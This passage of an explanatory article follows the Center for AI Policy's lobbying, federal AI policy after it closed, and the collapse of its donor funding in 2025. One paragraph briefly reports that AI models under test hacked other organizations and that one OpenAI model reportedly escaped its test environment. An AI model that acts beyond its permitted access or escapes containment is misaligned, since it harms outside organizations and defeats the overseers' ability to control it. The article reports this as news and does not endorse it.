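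The timing is consistent with CAIP having influenced Kean, but there are other explanations. In his answers to CAIP's questionnaire, Kean had already called for minimum cybersecurity standards and complained of Chinese theft of intellectual property, and CAIP endorsed him partly for AI bills he already supported. *Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats* (Office of Rep. Kean, 2024) cites recent incidents at Google, OpenAI and Meta and does not mention CAIP. Kean may have taken some phrases from the questionnaire to describe a concern he already had.

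Some evidence also suggests that CAIP's message did not get through to Congress. Congress spent much of two years on two non-binding reports about AI, and Green-Lowe complained that "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed the danger as unsupported by rigorous evidence. CAIP praised the House task force's "landmark" report in December 2024, but three weeks later it published an op-ed headed "How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety."

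Green-Lowe thought the best evidence of influence was that senior staff met CAIP repeatedly and asked for its advice. Several offices had invited it to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defense and spending bills, he said, and it submitted fifteen. He inferred that the same people would call on CAIP after a disaster. Williams, who had also worked at CAIP, was more cautious. He said "we don't really know" whether its work made a difference overall, but he thought its endorsements had probably helped a little, since bills with more endorsements tend to attract more cosponsors.

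### Federal policy since the closure

Parts of the federal government have since moved toward ideas like CAIP's, though there is no evidence that CAIP influenced this shift. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Rep. Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth" because companies could opt out.

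The administration soon showed it had other ways to make companies cooperate. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, treats the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

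CAIP had wanted licensing, but through an act of Congress. Its 2024 bill gave developers written criteria and a right of appeal. Without those, companies have trouble predicting what the government will do. In a letter that the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) published in August, the signatories warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models. A later president could also cancel the order, a risk that had led Green-Lowe to go to Congress.

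The idea of private audits has gained some support in Congress. The FRONTIER Act and a 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act both include independent auditors. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 liability proposal is only a model bill, like CAIP's.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that models they were testing had hacked other organizations. One OpenAI model had reportedly escaped from its test environment. In a letter dated 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) urged the Speaker of the House to schedule immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Green-Lowe had been preparing for a moment like this, but CAIP had closed in 2025.

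## Why did the money run out in 2025?

CAIP ran out of money because most of the large AI safety donors turned it down in 2025, and its reserves covered only about a month of spending. The donors' reasons are much less clear, because they have not published full explanations and most of what is known comes from rejection letters that Green-Lowe released. CAIP's staff disagreed about how much they themselves were to blame.

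### From easy money to a public appeal

Green-Lowe recalled that several donors wrote six-figure checks in 2024 after half an hour on Zoom. He estimated that raising enough money to pay a new employee for a year took about an hour of work, far less than finding the employee. He hired people as quickly as he could find suitable candidates, and the team kept growing until January 2025. But the Long-Term Future Fund had rejected CAIP with a form letter in March 2024.

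CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025. In his May appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that he had been surprised when the traditional AI safety funders refused to give anything that year. He listed eight that had declined: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the grant-maker Macroscopic Ventures, the crowdfunding site Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander and the funder JueYan Zhang. Manifund may not belong on the list, since someone from the site replied that it had not spoken with CAIP before and offered to pass on at least $50,000 if CAIP could raise that much there.

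CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, to keep its team. It had about $150,000 in the bank, so another month of normal spending would have left roughly $17,000 for unused vacation pay, unexpected bills and the cost of closing down.

CAIP still hoped for money from five sources, but it was slow to arrive, and Green-Lowe thought that even generous funding from all five would barely cover the year. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, CAIP's most notable institutional backer, would probably not pay out before September or October, and it had announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups. The Siegel Foundation had not yet agreed to accept an application. A private donor had pledged money to a tax-deductible partner organization that the tax authorities had not approved. CAIP had also just asked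 for donations on Manifund for a project on chemical and biological risks.

One reader of the appeal gave $10,000 after thinking about it overnight. Another didn't want to give alone, but would have joined a pact in which nobody paid unless the total was large enough. A third reader, also a donor, found it strange that a group whose staff had rarely posted on the Effective Altruism Forum was suddenly asking its users for $1.6 million. Green-Lowe conceded that CAIP perhaps should have posted earlier. He said it had never expected to raise much from the public and had appealed to them only as a last resort. He also reminded the third reader that the two of them had met in 2023, and that he had later sent him a 15-page estimate of CAIP's impact.

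The appeal did not raise enough. A few weeks later, Kraus announced in the last regular newsletter that CAIP was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future." In June, Green-Lowe wrote that he could not pay any staff and that CAIP had stopped operating for now. Williams published his own account of the closure in September.

Very little of CAIP still operates. Green-Lowe kept the corporation and the website going, and said he would return full-time if enough money came in. Kraus said a few small projects might be possible and hoped to keep writing for the newsletter's readers in a personal capacity. The website still has a donation page that doesn't mention the closure, so a visitor could easily think the group was still lobbying.

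### Could it have become smaller?

About 93% of CAIP's budget went to staff, so cutting travel or office space would have saved little. Green-Lowe considered cutting jobs but decided none of the plans made sense. With only one lobbyist, CAIP would have lost regular contact with important offices. The lobbyists also needed the support of policy and technology experts, organizers, a communications director, and managers. When CAIP had tried doing without some of these roles, congressional staff had asked whom it represented and whom it had consulted, and it had lost credibility because it had no good answer.

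He could have cut a part-time junior researcher, but that would have saved very little. He thought a professional fundraiser would raise more than she cost. CAIP had tried offering lower salaries in 2024, but the applicants had "serious and obvious problems."

This suggests that CAIP needed at least ten employees, but it had done most of its work with fewer. A smaller group would have been weaker, but it might have survived. By May, however, it was probably too late to shrink. Halving the budget would have cut spending to about $67,000 a month, but the reserves would still have run out in July, well before any money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund could have arrived. CAIP would have had to start making cuts in the winter, when it was still hiring.

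### What the funders told CAIP

Open Philanthropy gave the most informative refusal. It praised CAIP's policy ideas and progress in communications, and said CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first thought. But it did not think the record was strong enough, and wrote that "we still have doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes." It thought CAIP was better at developing policy and educating officials, which an ordinary charity could do. It also said that several other advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were not enough donors for all of them.

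Green-Lowe wrote in his appeal that none of the funders had any specific criticisms they were able to share. Open Philanthropy had made its decision by April, so he had presumably already seen this letter. The letter's doubts about the Center's political skill were a fairly specific criticism, though it gave no evidence for them and didn't say what a good lobbying record would look like.

Longview told CAIP that it was doing good work but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant recommenders said much the same. Another admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me." Macroscopic Ventures gave no reason.

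One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that wipes out humanity, and that it would give up honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe replied by citing three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about extinction, but he got no direct response. Another manager, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, told Green-Lowe that political advocacy seemed unpromising in general and that CAIP was not getting the results he was looking for. The manager repeatedly offered to write up his objections but never did.

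Green-Lowe's complaint was largely that funders relied on impressions and gossip, but the second manager had seen CAIP from the inside. He never explained his view in detail, and it may have been wrong.

At least one major donor tried to estimate how much good CAIP's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe couldn't see why this counted against CAIP, since he thought its bills would do far more good than most if they passed. But a bill that would do ten times as much good still has a lower expected benefit if it is a hundred times less likely to pass. Outsiders can't tell whether the calculation was fair without the donor's figures.

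A commenter on the appeal argued that when every large funder has turned a group down, small donors should suspect that the funders know of problems they haven't made public. He said funders have little to gain from criticizing a group publicly, and the people who warn them privately often want to stay anonymous. Green-Lowe replied that if a funder had told him whom CAIP had offended, or why its proposals were unrealistic, he would probably have accepted that the money was better spent elsewhere.

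### Larsen's exit and the hiring

Another commenter guessed that the funding had depended on Larsen, who was well connected in AI safety and whom donors knew and trusted. Green-Lowe came to agree, and thought the most important part of the story was that donors had read far too much into Larsen's departure. He granted that a founder's early exit was a legitimate mark against CAIP, but thought institutions should not have treated it as decisive.

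The dates fit this only loosely. Larsen left in the spring of 2024, and Green-Lowe says CAIP had a good reputation with donors that year. The effect may have been delayed until donors next had to decide whether to give. None of the rejection letters Green-Lowe published mentions Larsen, though donors may have preferred not to name him.

Williams placed more of the blame on how CAIP was run. Several people had told him that its biggest mistake was hiring too quickly, which left some employees in the wrong jobs and CAIP short of technical expertise and other skills. It later restructured, but some people still held positions that didn't suit them. He also thought CAIP lacked a clear direction. Its staff had different ideas about how to pursue the mission, which contributed to two members of the founding team leaving early.

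Williams did not name his sources, but his account fits what Green-Lowe wrote about 2024, when money came in faster than he could find people to spend it on. Green-Lowe spent about two weeks' work on each hire, but an inexperienced manager can choose each employee carefully and still build a team too fast. Green-Lowe wrote that if donors had told him in 2023 what results they expected, he might well have said he could not achieve them on the budget and turned down the work.

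### The risks of paying for advocacy

Williams found that few funders opposed advocacy altogether, but many set a very high bar for it. Some worried that a mediocre group would take up time that congressional staff might have given a better one. Williams thought the opposite was more likely, since a staffer who becomes interested in AI safety will want to hear from more people. His example was Representative Foster, who attended other AI safety events after speaking at CAIP's exhibition. One congressman is weak evidence, and Foster may have been interested anyway.

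Williams took more seriously the fear that clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue or produce a bad law, which could last for decades because Congress rarely repeals its laws. He replied that CAIP had worked to build relationships with both parties, that AI would become political with or without CAIP, and that critics could ask for a law that expired unless Congress renewed it. He accepted that the danger justified a higher bar for advocacy than for research, but thought funders had set it too high.

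CAIP's tax status made fundraising harder. Williams estimated that it put about 38% of American giving out of reach, and Open Philanthropy also cited it when refusing to fund CAIP. Green-Lowe thought an ordinary charity could do about 40% of CAIP's work, which the partner organization was meant to take over. CAIP would still have had to raise almost $1 million of its $1.6 million annual budget from donors willing to pay for lobbying. But CAIP was also a 501(c)(4) in 2024, when donors were generous, so its tax status alone cannot explain the sudden drop in funding.

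A reader who worked in government relations suggested that press coverage had frightened donors. Politico and others had linked AI safety groups to their funders, which made it riskier for a prominent person to support federal lobbying. The reader did not know whether this had affected CAIP. Green-Lowe claimed that coverage had become much friendlier during CAIP's lifetime. If he was right, press coverage doesn't easily explain why donors left in 2025.

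Other commenters suspected a conflict of interest, since many big funders had invested in AI companies or were close to people who had. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. The commenter who brought this up had in mind a subtler bias than greed. Williams doubted that profit played a role. He thought some funders trusted the companies more than CAIP did, and so considered it too early to lobby against them. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is a counterexample, since his money had helped to keep CAIP going.

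Politics may also have restricted the largest funder. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy. He said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors, and the shortage was of promising projects, not money. CAIP had rewritten its bill to appeal to Republicans, but it lobbied both parties, and nothing in Open Philanthropy's letter suggests that its appeal to Republicans was the problem.

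### Green-Lowe's case against the funders

Green-Lowe blamed the way AI safety donors made decisions in general. His seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, begins with the appeal for CAIP. In the next four posts, he argues that good policies do not spread without advocates, that the movement has too few advocates, that it has already done enough basic research, and that nobody is promoting many of the resulting ideas. In the last two, he criticizes the funders' staff and methods.

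He went through the websites of organizations working on AI governance in the United States and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out CAIP's ten employees because he expected them to lose their jobs. Including them would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He calculated that the ratio would still be almost three to one if researchers also spent a tenth of their time on advocacy. He sorted people mainly by job title and did not publish the list, though he offered to share it with anyone with a good reason to see it.

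Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive, but if there are only two people on the site, making one of them a surveyor halves the number of builders. He argued that governance research is useful mainly because it helps advocates, so there should be fewer researchers than advocates. This assumes that someone already knows which policies to advocate. Green-Lowe thought the movement did, and he described eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted properly or taken to Congress. A funder who thinks the existing proposals might do harm has more reason to pay for research.

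He suspected that donors favored research because so many of their staff had been researchers. At the five largest AI safety funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political experts. Only one person definitely qualified as a political expert. The other four came from counting five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with a little experience as 15% each. The ratio of almost four to one is rough, because it depends on these weights and on online biographies, but the funders do seem to be short of political experience.

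He also complained that the funders had no formal way of comparing applications. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges gave points for specific results, such as up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance, and applicants could see the scores. He wrote that CAIP had been left "to blunder in the dark" without similar criteria, and he wanted AI safety funders to publish them. He would let funders overrule the points if they explained why.

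The funders did have some procedures. Open Philanthropy had published a list of considerations, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgment, but said it weighed them "holistically." At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers scored applications from -5 to +5 and funded those whose average score passed a threshold. Green-Lowe objected that a single number did not show what the score was for.

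Some grant-makers defended their informality. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that he didn't think any functional fund had "formalized grantmaking criteria," and that his fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Green-Lowe had counterexamples. Another grant-maker warned that if funders rewarded meetings with Congress, groups would fill their calendars with useless ones. Green-Lowe answered that a good scoring system could also measure the quality of the meetings. The former CAIP employee at the Long-Term Future Fund had once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms," each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but he later decided that such estimates were too hard to make and that funders mostly had to rely on judgment.

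Green-Lowe was right that CAIP deserved better explanations. Clear criteria might have spared it months of work or persuaded it to stay small, but they might not have kept it open. CAIP could show results on the measures he suggested, which included meetings, press mentions and edits to bills, but a funder who counted laws passed would have given it nothing. Even if funders had spent more on advocacy, the money might not have gone to CAIP, since Open Philanthropy and Longview both said they preferred other groups working on AI policy.

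### Williams's second thoughts

When Williams began his account of the closure, he believed that funders were broadly against advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funding world, he decided this was too strong and that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more than he had thought. He added that none of these people had argued that CAIP did more harm than good, and that as far as he knew, every funder had evaluated it at least briefly.

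He still thought advocacy got too little funding. From published grants, he estimated that less than 2% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy of the kind a 501(c)(4) does. Funders do not publish all their grants, and some are especially discreet about political ones, so he was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5% as a best guess. Williams thought total spending on AI safety was probably about $800 million a year, but could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. At 2.5% of $800 million, advocacy would have received about $20 million a year, but the extremes of both ranges allow for as little as $4 million or as much as $300 million.

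If funding for advocacy totaled $20 million, CAIP's budget would have been 8% of it, which helps explain why donors compared CAIP so closely with its rivals. Williams wanted total funding to grow. He called for a "CAIP 2.0" that would again tell Congress openly about catastrophic risk and promote ambitious laws, and for a separate organization to train advocates. He knew of more than ten programs that trained AI safety researchers but none that led directly into advocacy. He said Open Philanthropy seemed open to applications for the training organization.

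Several people told him they were excited by the idea of a successor. Before leaving CAIP, he had put together a package of its internal documents for anyone who wanted to start one, and he planned to save part of his own donations to help.
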